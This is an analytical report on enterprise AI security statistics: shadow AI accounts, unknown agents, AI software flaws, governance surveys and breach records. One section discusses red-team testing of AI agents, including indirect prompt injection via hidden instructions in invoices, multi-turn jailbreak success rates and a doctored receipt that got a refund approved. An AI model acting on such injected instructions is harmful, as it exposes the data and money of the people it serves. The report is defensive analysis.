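Verizon's reports are unusually useful because they measure both AI use and one control on it at two dates. The control is whether employees use a company account or a personal one. With a company account, the company can usually set how long the AI tool keeps employees' data, see who has logged in, and close the account when someone leaves. It can do little of this with a personal account.

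In the 2026 summary, 67% of AI users were on non-corporate accounts. For the previous edition, IT Brew's *Verizon’s DBIR sees more ‘self-inflicted’ GenAI troubles* (2025) reports that 15% of employees used AI and 72% of those users identified themselves with non-corporate email addresses. Multiplying each year's share of employees who use AI by the share of those users on non-corporate accounts gives the share of all employees who use AI outside company accounts, which was about 11% in the 2025 report and about 30% in the 2026 report.

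| Per 1,000 employees | 2025 report | 2026 report | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI users | 150 | 450 | 3.0 times |
| Users on non-corporate accounts | 108 | about 302 | 2.8 times |
| Users on corporate accounts | 42 | about 148 | 3.5 times |

On these figures, managed accounts grew faster than AI use, so the claim that use is outpacing them is wrong about the rates. The share of users on corporate accounts rose from 28% to 33%, but the number of employees using AI outside those accounts nearly tripled. To keep that number at 108 per 1,000, companies would have had to cut the non-corporate share from 72% to 24%. A security chief who told the board that control had improved and a vendor who told it that exposure had almost tripled would both be telling the truth.

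The number of people using AI outside company accounts is the better guide to how many might leak something, while the share shows more about whether the company is getting better at offering accounts and persuading people to use them. A company that watches only the share may relax too soon. If it watches only the number, it may think a programme is failing when it is working but too small.

The most important assumption in this calculation is that the 67% applies to the same people as the 45%. The 2025 figures were explicit about this, but the 2026 summary refers only to "users", which could include people who open a chatbot once a month. If regular users are more likely than occasional ones to have a company account, the true figure is below 30%.

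Rounding matters much less. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) gives the earlier share of AI users as 15%, while the security company DomainTools gives 14% in its summary of the report. Using 14% lowers that year's result from about 11% to about 10%.

The definition of a regular user could make a much bigger difference. In its earlier report, Verizon counted employees who "routinely accessed" AI platforms, and in the later one it counted those it considers "regular users". In the LayerX data published by Akamai, about 18% of employees used AI weekly, 30% monthly and 41% quarterly. Moving the threshold from weekly to quarterly would more than double the number of users counted, even if nobody changed their habits. Verizon may well have kept the same threshold, and AI use surely grew, but whether it exactly tripled depends on the threshold staying fixed and the companies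 in the data remaining similar.

A non-corporate account also doesn't necessarily mean unapproved use. Someone might use a personal account for a tool the company allows, or a company email address for one it doesn't know about. Corporate accounts can be weak controls, too. DomainTools reports that a further 17% of users in the 2025 data had corporate email addresses but didn't go through the company's own login system. That leaves about 11% of users, or fewer than 2% of all employees, who logged in through that system. So for most of the 42 people per 1,000 in the "corporate" row, the company may have controlled little more than the email address.

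Akamai found that 47% of conversations took place under personal identities, while Verizon found that 67% of users were on personal accounts. Both findings can be true because Akamai counts conversations and Verizon counts people. Suppose three employees use AI, two on personal accounts with 10 conversations each and one on a company account with 25. Two-thirds of the users are on personal accounts, but only 44% of the conversations are. The samples also differ, so the lower figure isn't evidence of progress.

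Employees can also use a personal subscription under a company email address. In the LayerX data, 14.4% of the conversations under corporate identities ran on personal licences, mostly outside the contracts that a company negotiates. Together with the conversations under personal identities, these bring the share outside company licences to about 55%. Akamai's text describes the 14.4% as a share of all conversations, which would bring the total to about 62%, but its own chart shows it as a share of conversations under corporate identities.

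Whether staff use corporate accounts depends heavily on the product. They used them for 98% of conversations with Gemini Enterprise and 91% of those with the version of Copilot built into Microsoft's office software, but held more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations under personal identities. This difference is partly true by definition, because companies buy the first two products for their staff, but it also suggests that supplying a usable tool is itself a control. Adams and Sasse's findings on passwords suggest the same.

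### Counting agents that nobody knew about

There is less evidence on agents than on chatbots, even though an agent can keep its access after its creator has forgotten about it.

BDO cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year, while 68% claimed strong visibility into their agents. BDO calls this mismatch a confidence gap. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least half must have both found unknown agents and claimed strong visibility, since the two figures add up to 150%. BDO gives neither the sample size nor the sponsor, so it is hard to know how widely the results apply.

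A more favourable interpretation is that the figure partly reflects good detection. An organisation with an excellent inventory system may find many unknown agents in its first year, while one with no system will find none. Elsewhere in the article, BDO describes the same 82% as enterprises that "have unknown AI agents operating in their environments", but an agent that somebody has discovered is no longer unknown. Because the question measures both past ignorance and present detection, a higher figure next year could mean that either had increased.

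Only 21% of organisations had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Detection doesn't affect this figure, since an organisation either has a process or doesn't. Without one, the number of agents with live permissions tends to rise even if staff create them at a steady rate. Suppose the pump manufacturer's employees create two agents a month and remove none. After two years the company has 48. If each agent were removed after six months, the number would level off at 12.

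*Policy without control* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) reports that only 46% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 survey said they secured non-human identities, such as the accounts that agents use, in their AI workflows. Like the 21%, this figure covers only one date. It shows that many organisations lack this control, but showing that the gap is growing would require answers to the same question from a year earlier.

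### Counting flaws in AI software

A reported software flaw usually gets an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A rising number of entries for AI software might show that its makers are adding weaknesses faster than they can secure the software.

For *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security vendor Trend Micro searched about 330,000 entries in a catalogue of software flaws, using keywords to find possible AI flaws and then a language model to confirm them. They counted 2,130 AI flaws in 2025, up 34.6%, while entries for all software rose 17.9%. AI flaws made up a record 4.42% of that year's entries.

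Growth in AI flaws slowed in 2025, according to Girnus and colleagues' own counts, although they call the trend a sustained acceleration. AI flaws rose from 692 in 2023 to 1,583 in 2024, an increase of 891, or about 129%. In 2025 they rose by 547, or about 35%. They are still growing about twice as fast as flaws in general, down from more than three times as fast in 2024.

A flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has looked for it. In 2021, the number of AI entries jumped from 194 to 539, mainly because Google had systematically audited TensorFlow, its software for building AI models. Girnus and colleagues describe that jump as artificial. The higher count made AI look more dangerous, although TensorFlow presumably became safer that year because its maintainers learned of flaws they could fix.

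Girnus and colleagues argue that 2025 was different because the increase covered many kinds of software rather than one company's audit. A single audit therefore can't explain the increase, but wider attention from researchers could. In the same year, the hacking competition Pwn2Own introduced a category for AI infrastructure. Girnus and colleagues expect more discoveries because they have typically surged after researchers turned to a new class of product. If so, some of next year's growth will also come from people looking harder.

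The definition of AI software is also very broad. About half of all the flaws counted since 2018 are in graphics chips and related software, including Nvidia's drivers. These chips run AI models, but engineers also use them for ordinary design work. Flaws in this group rose by 21.6% in 2025, not much faster than flaws in general.

The increase was far larger in the software that the weakest-link claim is about. Flaws in agents rose from 74 to 263. Flaws in servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data, rose from none to 95. The categories overlap, so adding these numbers would count some flaws twice. The numbers are good evidence that agent software has many flaws and that researchers have started to find them, but weaker evidence about any particular company, which may use none of the affected products or may have installed every fix.

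The severity scores are also easy to misquote. Of the AI flaws since 2018, 1,593 had a high or critical score. This is 48.9% of the scored flaws but only 26.2% of all AI flaws, because nearly half have no score. Trend Micro's article gives both percentages correctly in one place but elsewhere calls 26.2% a share of scored flaws. Neither percentage shows whether AI software is getting worse. The number of severe flaws rose by 32% in 2025, slightly less than the increase in all AI flaws.

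### Whether the controls weakened

Most evidence about controls comes from the annual survey of breached organisations that the Ponemon Institute conducts for IBM. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the share of these organisations without AI governance rose from 63% in 2025 to 68% in 2026, while the share requiring IT approval before anyone deploys AI fell from 45% to 38%. If AI use rose over the same period, the claim that it is growing faster than these controls would hold under any definition of "faster".

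The first figure, 63%, included organisations that were still developing a policy, according to IBM's earlier announcement (2025). ComplexDiscovery, a publication about legal technology, reports these organisations separately for both years.

| State of AI governance policy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 41% | 35% |
| Policy in development | 22% | 33% |
| Policy in place | 37% | 32% |

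Fewer organisations had no policy at all, which is an improvement, but fewer also had a finished one. The middle group changed by far the most. Some companies may have withdrawn old policies to rewrite them for agents, but the survey can't show this because Ponemon recruits different organisations each year rather than tracking the same ones.

Changes of this size can also arise by chance. Even if nothing had changed, two random samples of 600 organisations would differ by five percentage points or more about one time in fifteen. The rise from 22% to 33% is much too large to be explained this way. However, Ponemon chose IBM's samples by judgement rather than at random, so a change in who took part could have produced any of these differences, and no margin of error can account for that.

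Of the six specific controls that IBM measured in both years, five became less common, ComplexDiscovery reports.

| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deployment | 45% | 38% |
| Governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Governance frameworks | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

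The same organisations answered all six questions, so the five declines of five to seven points are weaker evidence than five independent results would be. If the 2026 sample happened to include more companies with immature security, the figures for most of the controls would fall together.

The apparent fall in audits from 34% to 29% could be a rise, depending on which organisations the 2026 figure covers. In its 2025 announcement, IBM gave the 34% as a share of organisations that already had AI policies. Only 37% had one, so the companies known to be running audits made up about 13% of the sample. If the 2026 figure has the same base, that share fell to about 9%. If it covers every organisation, as ComplexDiscovery's discussion implies, the share more than doubled, from 13% to 29%. The first interpretation is more likely, because IBM presents the two years as comparable.

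Most of these controls also limit AI use only indirectly. A policy can exist without anyone reading it, and a training course may have no effect on what a salesperson pastes into a chatbot. Access controls are more direct. In 2026, 40% of the breached organisations applied them to their AI models and data, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). More than half planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach, 88% more than the year before. These plans don't show that controls are in place, but they are evidence against the idea that companies are indifferent to the gap.

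Every organisation in the survey had also suffered a breach, which might make the controls look worse than they are at companies in general. ComplexDiscovery notes that the researchers believe their sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, which could have the opposite effect. IBM sells products for managing identities and access, and its survey asks people to describe their own employers' failings. The combined effect on the 68% is unknown. A fall in the same survey is better evidence than a comparison between two surveys, but it describes the companies that took part, and these change every year.

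The figures on use and control also come from different companies, and any overlap between Verizon's users, Zscaler's traffic and IBM's policies is accidental. Even with Zscaler's 83% growth and IBM's five-point decline, the companies sending the most data to AI tools may also have the best controls. Large banks, for instance, may do both. Only figures that track use and control in the same organisations could rule this out, and among these sources only Verizon's come close.

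A company can measure this itself if it counts the same way each time. ComplexDiscovery suggests looking for unapproved AI in network traffic, browser records, login records and expense claims for unbudgeted subscriptions. Suppose the pump manufacturer finds 12 AI tools in its login records in January, six of them approved. By July it also monitors browsers, and it finds 40 tools in total. The login records alone now show 18 tools, 12 of them approved. By the January method, AI use has grown by half, approvals have doubled, and the number of unapproved tools is still six. The other 22 tools need attention, but some of them may already have been in use in January.

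## Testing AI systems by attacking them

Adversarial testing was the only one of the six AI controls in IBM's surveys to become more common. It is also the only one that shows directly whether an attack would work. Many of the most alarming figures about AI security come from these tests, whose results depend on choices the testers made beforehand.

### How testers set up an attack

The first step in a test is to set its scope, which covers the systems testers may attack and the inputs they may use. They might attack a bare model, a finished application, or an application together with the data and tools it can reach. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), an article by a consultancy that sells such tests, describes a test of the widest kind. A retailer's AI system checked customers' photographs of receipts and paid refunds automatically, passing doubtful cases to staff. Kroll's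 testers used a doctored receipt to get a refund approved immediately, without staff review. A test of the model alone could have shown that it was easy to mislead, but not that this would cost the retailer money.

Testers also have to define what counts as a successful attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a public competition, organised by the security firm Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack AI agents with indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the instructions are hidden in material the agent reads rather than typed into a chat. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, as did American and British government testers. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from its user, according to Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*. An agent that sent customer records to a stranger but told its user would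 therefore have passed the test.

The number of attempts matters as much as the definition. In three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages count a beginner's first guess the same as an expert's best effort. In another Gray Swan test, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, about nine times the rate in the first test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

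Some testers work through a fixed list of attacks, while others adapt each attack to the system's last response. A fixed list makes it easy to compare models, but it can miss what a persistent attacker would find. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Over several turns, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro. Longer conversations don't always favour the attacker, since the rate against Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points. The model's settings also affect the results. Letting Grok 4.1 Fast reason before answering cut the success rate of the longer attacks by about 45 percentage points.

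Finally, testers rate the severity of each flaw, usually from low to critical, by judging how easily someone could exploit it and how much harm would follow. Prompt injection is difficult to rate because, according to Kroll, its danger depends on what an attacker can combine it with. Kroll carried out more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI in 2025 and frequently found this flaw.

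### Cobalt's serious findings

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reported results from tests at more than 2,700 organisations in its April 2026 announcement, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI applications as high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Companies had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings. The figure in the previous year's report was 21%, according to the *State of Pentesting Report 2026* by Cyentia Institute, the research firm that analysed the data for Cobalt. The data cover more than 16,500 tests over five years.

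Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) restates the first result as AI applications producing high-risk findings "at 2.7x the rate of conventional software". But 32% and 12% are shares of findings, not rates. Suppose testers find 10 flaws in the pump manufacturer's invoice agent, 3 of them serious, and 50 in its ordering website, 6 of them serious. The agent has the higher share, 30% against 12%, but the website has twice as many serious flaws. Comparing rates would require a measure such as serious findings per test or per day of testing, which Cobalt's announcement doesn't give.

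A high share of serious flaws can also mean that testers recorded few minor ones. Tests of ordinary websites often find many small configuration errors, which lower that share. Testers may record such errors less often for AI applications.

An "AI finding" doesn't have to involve AI. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) lists SQL injection as the most common finding in the company's 2024 tests of AI applications, at 19.4%. SQL injection is an old type of web flaw in which an attacker's input runs as a database command. Stored cross-site scripting, another old web flaw, made up 9.7%. Together the two accounted for 29% of the findings, compared with 11.5% for prompt injection. Some of the SQL flaws may have been reachable only through the model, but a company could fix many of them without knowing anything about AI.

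Repair rates are better evidence of a difference between AI and other software. In its announcement of the previous year's results, Cobalt (2025) reported that companies had fixed 69% of serious findings across all kinds of test but only 21% of those in AI tests. For 2026, Cyentia reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. The 38%, however, seems to pool findings from all organisations, so the gap between the two figures isn't a fair measure of how far AI lags behind.

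Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, blames the low repair rate largely on flaws inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. Ollmann suggests reducing the risk by blocking the model's access to data. A company that did this could make a flaw nearly harmless and still have it counted as unfixed, as would happen with the restricted booking assistant.

Cobalt slightly exaggerates the backlog when it writes that two serious AI flaws remain open for every one that a company fixes. At a repair rate of 38%, about 1.6 remain open for every one fixed. The 2025 report gives an average repair time of 19 days for serious AI flaws, the shortest for any type of test. This average covers only the flaws that companies fixed, and Cobalt suspects that these were the easy ones.

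Cobalt reports that the 2.7-fold ratio held for two consecutive years, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the same findings probably appear in both reports. The 2025 report used AI tests from 2022 to 2025, and the 2026 edition covers five years of tests. Because of this overlap, the rise in repairs from 21% to 38% may understate the improvement. If the total still includes the older, mostly unfixed findings, companies either fixed well over 38% of the newer ones or went back and fixed some of the old ones.

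The announcement's headline comes from a separate survey of 450 security professionals. One in five said their organisation had experienced a security incident involving a language model, but 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, so the true share in this sample could be anywhere from about 20% to 57%.

### Zscaler's sixteen minutes

Zscaler reported in a January announcement that every AI system it had analysed had critical flaws, that the median time to the first critical failure was 16 minutes, and that 90% of systems failed within 90 minutes. The figures come from a case study in Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026), which covers at least 25 corporate environments and about 222,000 attacks, of which roughly 199,000 ran without an error.

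The case study doesn't define a critical failure, but it lists the types of test that systems failed most often, led by bias (49%) and off-topic answers (47%). "Competitor check", presumably a test of how a system talks about rival companies, has a failure rate of 45%, well above privacy violations (33%) and phishing (30%). A support bot that recommends a rival's pumps might embarrass the pump manufacturer, but it wouldn't give anyone access to the company's network. CIO Dive nevertheless reported the results as showing that AI tools remain highly vulnerable to cyberattacks.

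Another part of the case study suggests that some of the critical failures had little to do with security. Zscaler found security problems in 64 "pairs", or 67%, which implies a total of about 95, but it doesn't explain what a pair is. If each pair is one tested system, about a third of the systems had no security problem, yet Zscaler counted a critical vulnerability in all of them.

The 16-minute figure also depends on how fast the testers worked. A tool that sends twice as many attacks per minute will find the first flaw in roughly half the time. Zscaler also reports that the first test uncovered a critical vulnerability in 72% of enterprises, but a test probably involved more than one question. If both figures describe the same systems, many of these first tests must have been long batches of prompts, because half the systems lasted 16 minutes or more.

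Zscaler concludes that simple attacks work best. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 60% of the time, more often than any of the seven other methods. Zscaler writes that this method also had the largest sample, but its chart gives the same sample size, 135,443, for all eight. That would total more than a million attacks, nearly five times the number Zscaler ran, so the sample sizes can't all be right.

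Even if all 25 failures were serious, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least about 89% of such AI systems would fail this test, not that all would. If a share *q* of such systems would fail, the chance that 25 chosen independently would all fail is *q*^25, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.89.

This lower bound applies only to systems like those Zscaler tested, at companies willing to allow the tests. It also depends on the results being independent. If most of the 25 environments relied on the same few models, the tests provide less information than 25 independent results would, and the bound should be lower.

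In July, the same numbers appeared again as measurements of something else. *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* (Underhill, 2026) describes a 90-day project in which Zscaler used AI models to look for weaknesses in dozens of companies. It reports a median time of 16 minutes to the first critical security failure in a company's whole environment, with 90% of environments having such a failure in under 90 minutes. It seems more likely that someone reused the January figures than that Zscaler measured identical times in two different projects.

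### One attempt and a hundred

The number of attacks largely explains why every system failed. The 199,000 completed attacks across 25 environments come to an average of about 8,000 per environment, and even a very small chance of success adds up over that many tries.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 63% for a hundred. A system that resisted 99.9% of attacks would still almost certainly fail at least once in 8,000 attempts.

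The same arithmetic applies to people. In the invented figures for the pump manufacturer, 0.2% of attempts on staff logins succeed, but the company faces 2,000 attempts a year, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. A vendor of phishing drills could probably report that every workforce it tested had failed.

But real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 at three numbers of attempts, which can be used to check the formula.

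| Attempts | Measured success rate | Formula, starting from 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula is fairly close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, most likely because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that an attacker who makes a hundred attempts on each task will succeed on 63% of them, but the actual figure is only 43%. An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, so it is only a rough guide. Testers should measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of measuring it at one and calculating the rest.

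Testers can try a hundred times without anyone blocking them, but a real attacker also risks detection with each failed attempt. Suppose each malicious invoice has a 1% chance of deceiving the pump manufacturer's agent and a 5% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the sender. The attacker will succeed before anyone notices only about one time in six, no matter how many invoices are ready to send. Better detection could therefore protect the company even if the agent got no better at resisting attacks.

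### Results for recent models

AI developers publish some of their own attack tests in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how it performed. VentureBeat compared what developers published and found that Anthropic gave prompt injection results for four kinds of use, including coding and browsing, and showed how some of them changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google gave no figures. A developer may publish more bad results only because it tested more thoroughly.

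The comparison also shows how much depends on safeguards, the extra filters and checks that a developer puts around a model. Attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. The 0.5% figure is the relevant one for someone using Anthropic's own browser product. A company that builds its own agent on the same model, without equivalent protection, could face a rate much closer to 31.5%.

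Results vary just as widely with the kind of work an agent does. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported attack success rates from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the setting, the safeguards and whether the attacker had one attempt or 200, so a vendor could accurately quote either figure.

Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. How well the model resists attack depends on what that percentage measures. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to mislead. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, the formula gives an attacker a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 tries.

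In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent, reversing the calculation used for Zscaler's 25 failures shows, with 95% confidence, that attackers would succeed in no more than about 2.3% of similar scenarios. That is a very good result, but it doesn't cover attacks unlike the ones in the test.

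The same model did less well on Gray Swan's external benchmark. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence of progress than a comparison with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts, because that figure appears to come from a test with a different set of attacks.

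TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the results OpenAI added for GPT-5.6 in August. An automated attacker typing directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the version called Sol. Attacks hidden in material that an agent processes succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The pump manufacturer's invoice agent faces the second kind of attack, so the 0.05% figure would be badly misleading for it. OpenAI's figures can't be ranked against Anthropic's because the two companies used different attacks and tasks.

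Both companies have since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September system card, reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection had improved again. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Fable 5.2, released in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The newest models may therefore be harder to mislead than the summer figures suggest. But a company benefits only once it switches to them, and a forgotten agent could run on an old model for a long time.

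Good test results can also create too much confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Similarly, a 0% attack success rate doesn't establish that a system will resist every attack.

### The missing comparison

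These tests mostly compare AI systems with each other, not with employees or conventional programs doing the same task. A fair comparison with employees or programs would also have to give attackers the same number of attempts against each.

Kroll describes a case where such a test would have been possible. A company's AI phone agent checks callers' identities by asking about their past transactions, and callers who pass can reset their passwords. The agent follows the same process that human staff had used for years. Kroll examined how an attacker might exploit the AI agent but didn't test the human staff. Its article calls their process "proven", although years of use don't show how often callers deceived the staff.

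Cobalt could compare AI applications with ordinary software, because it tests both and rates the severity of the flaws it finds. If it published the number of serious flaws found per day of testing, for applications of similar size and purpose, readers could see whether AI applications have more of them. That comparison still wouldn't show how likely an attacker is to get the customer records.

In its July project, Zscaler examined AI and ordinary weaknesses in the same companies, which removes one source of bias. It found "ungoverned AI exposure" at all of them, but 90% also had remote-access appliances exposed to the internet, and 53% had internet-facing systems with flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. Underhill doesn't report how often attacks through each of these succeeded. The number of companies with each weakness can't show which is worse, because a fully updated appliance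 may be quite safe even when exposed, while a known flaw in an exposed server may give an attacker a way in that day.

Comparing an AI test with an ordinary phishing drill also wouldn't show whether AI or staff are the weaker link. In a drill, an employee might get one email a month, and a click counts as a failure even if nothing is lost. An AI test might allow 200 attempts and count only harmful actions. If 4% of staff click and 2% of attacks on an agent succeed, the agent isn't necessarily safer, because the two percentages measure different things.

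Bookkeepers and AI invoice agents could have the same average failure rate but very different risks of many failures at once. An email that deceives one bookkeeper may not deceive the next, but a document that misleads one invoice agent has a good chance of misleading every company's copy of that agent if the copies share a model and similar settings.

Attack tests can show that a particular AI system has a flaw worth fixing. They can also compare two models on one benchmark, or measure a control's effect by testing the same agent with and without it, as in the tests of the browser agent running Opus 4.8. Without a matched comparison with employees, they can't show whether agents are easier or harder to deceive than employees are.

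The pump manufacturer could run the comparison itself by sending harmless fake invoices to both its agent and its bookkeeper. If the agent's true failure rate were 20% and the bookkeeper's 2%, about 50 invoices to each would probably reveal the difference. If the rates were 4% and 2%, the company would need to send more than 1,100 to each, and a bookkeeper who received that many fake invoices would soon notice. A testing firm with hundreds of clients could send a few to the agent and bookkeeper at each one and combine the results.

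## Reading breach records for AI's share

Attack tests show what an attacker could do to a company, but only counts of real incidents can show whether attackers actually get in through AI more often than by other routes. Investigators' case files, surveys of breached companies and insurance claims all provide such counts, but each source is incomplete.

| Record | What it counts | What it misses |
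|---|---|---|
| Investigators' case files | Incidents that someone investigated or made public | Breaches nobody noticed, and steps that investigators couldn't reconstruct |
| Surveys of breached companies | What staff say happened to their employer | Companies without a breach, and whatever respondents don't know or won't say |
| Insurance claims | Losses that policyholders reported | Uninsured companies, losses too small to claim and, often, how the attacker got in |

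Case files and surveys are most useful for finding the most common entry point, and claims for estimating expected yearly loss.

### Verizon's entry points

The best-known collection of case files is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. The analysts looked for the earliest step they could establish in each breach, except those that came from employees' mistakes or from insiders misusing their access.

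| Entry point | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting | Not listed | 6% |

Pretexting means deceiving someone in a live exchange, for example by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a password. Verizon added it to the list in 2026, and it now includes some breaches that would previously have counted under stolen credentials. Without this change, the figure for stolen credentials would have been 16%, so the change accounts for about a third of the apparent fall.

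Ranking attack methods by how often they start a breach also understates the methods attackers use later. Attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches, three times as often as they started with them. Such a ranking would count the attack on the pump manufacturer only as phishing, although the attack also needed an unpatched server.

A third party was involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30%, but this category overlaps with the entry points. Verizon counts a breach here if the attacker exploited a flaw in a vendor's product, took data that a vendor was storing, or came in through a vendor's connection to the victim. Most of the breaches that began with a software flaw therefore also count as third-party breaches. The pump manufacturer's case would probably count because another company wrote the software on its old server.

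These percentages, including the 31%, describe recorded breaches, not a company's chance of being attacked. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the report, explains that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, and the details reach one of the contributors.

Verizon puts the random error for breaches at no more than 0.9 percentage points, but the choice of cases could affect the figures far more. For the 2026 edition, it collected more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns and the activity of ransomware gangs. The analysts warn that ransomware, which appeared in 48% of breaches, may be overrepresented. They also warn that gangs sometimes invent victims to look more successful. If these gangs rely on software flaws more than other attackers do, the bulk collection would have helped push flaws into first place.

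The ranking also varies by industry. In manufacturing, Verizon found that 38% of breaches began with a software flaw, 13% with phishing and 11% with stolen credentials. In finance, the figures were much closer, at 22%, 20% and 15%. The pump manufacturer should start from the manufacturing figures and adjust them using its own incidents and penetration tests, which Martin-Vegue considers strong evidence.

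### Where an attack on an AI system would be recorded

AI doesn't appear in the list of entry points, but some breaches could still have begun with an AI system. Verizon classifies incidents with a standard vocabulary that has seven types of action, including hacking, malware, social attacks and error. The main types of asset are servers, people, user devices, network equipment and storage media. Neither list has a category for AI, and the definition of a person jokingly excludes AI chatbots.

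Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice and the pump manufacturer's agent sends out the customer records. An investigator would probably record this as an attack on a server. The investigator might classify the action as hacking, because the attacker got around a security mechanism, or as a social attack, because the attacker used deception. The social category, however, is meant for attacks that deceive people. If the attacker instead exploited a flaw in the software that runs the agent, the case would count toward the 31%, and if the attacker logged in to the agent's control panel with a stolen password, it would count toward the 13%.

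Leaks through chatbots wouldn't appear among the entry points. Verizon classifies an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home as misusing access for convenience. Pasting the same data into a personal chatbot account would presumably fall into the same category, which the entry-point figures exclude. The ranking could therefore stay the same even if such leaks became ten times as common.

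Whether a breach counts as an AI incident can depend on who classifies it. In one of the best-known campaigns of 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool for company websites, and used them to take data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Verizon discusses this as a third-party breach. Someone compiling a list of AI incidents could include it, even though the attackers needed the tokens and not the chatbot.

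Some attacks on AI may also be among the breaches that nobody could classify. The four listed entry points account for only 66% of the 20,023 breaches on which Verizon based its entry-point figures. That total is almost the same as the roughly 20,100 left after subtracting errors and misuse from all the breaches, so it seems to include many breaches with an unknown or unlisted first step, perhaps 6,800. In principle, the most common entry point could be among them. Contributors would very likely have noticed a pattern if thousands of breaches had begun with AI systems, but they could easily have missed a few hundred.

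Adding a category for AI would help, though the first few years of results would need careful reading. Verizon recently reclassified some remote-access cases from servers to network equipment. That raised the previous year's share for network equipment from 0.3% to 1.5%, with no change in what attackers had done. A new AI category could grow just as quickly while investigators learned to use it.

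The data also end in October 2025, so they can't show what has happened with the agents companies have started using since then.

### How 31% became an AI figure

In Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Attackers were exploiting such flaws long before they had language models. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* wrongly attributed the whole share to AI in its headline, "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT) repeated the mistake in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), three days after Verizon's report came out.

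The mistake probably began with Verizon's press release, which reported that nearly a third of breaches start with the exploitation of a vulnerability "in an AI world". Two sentences later, it discusses attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster. A hurried reader could easily combine the two claims, but the breach records behind the 31% figure don't show which attackers used AI.

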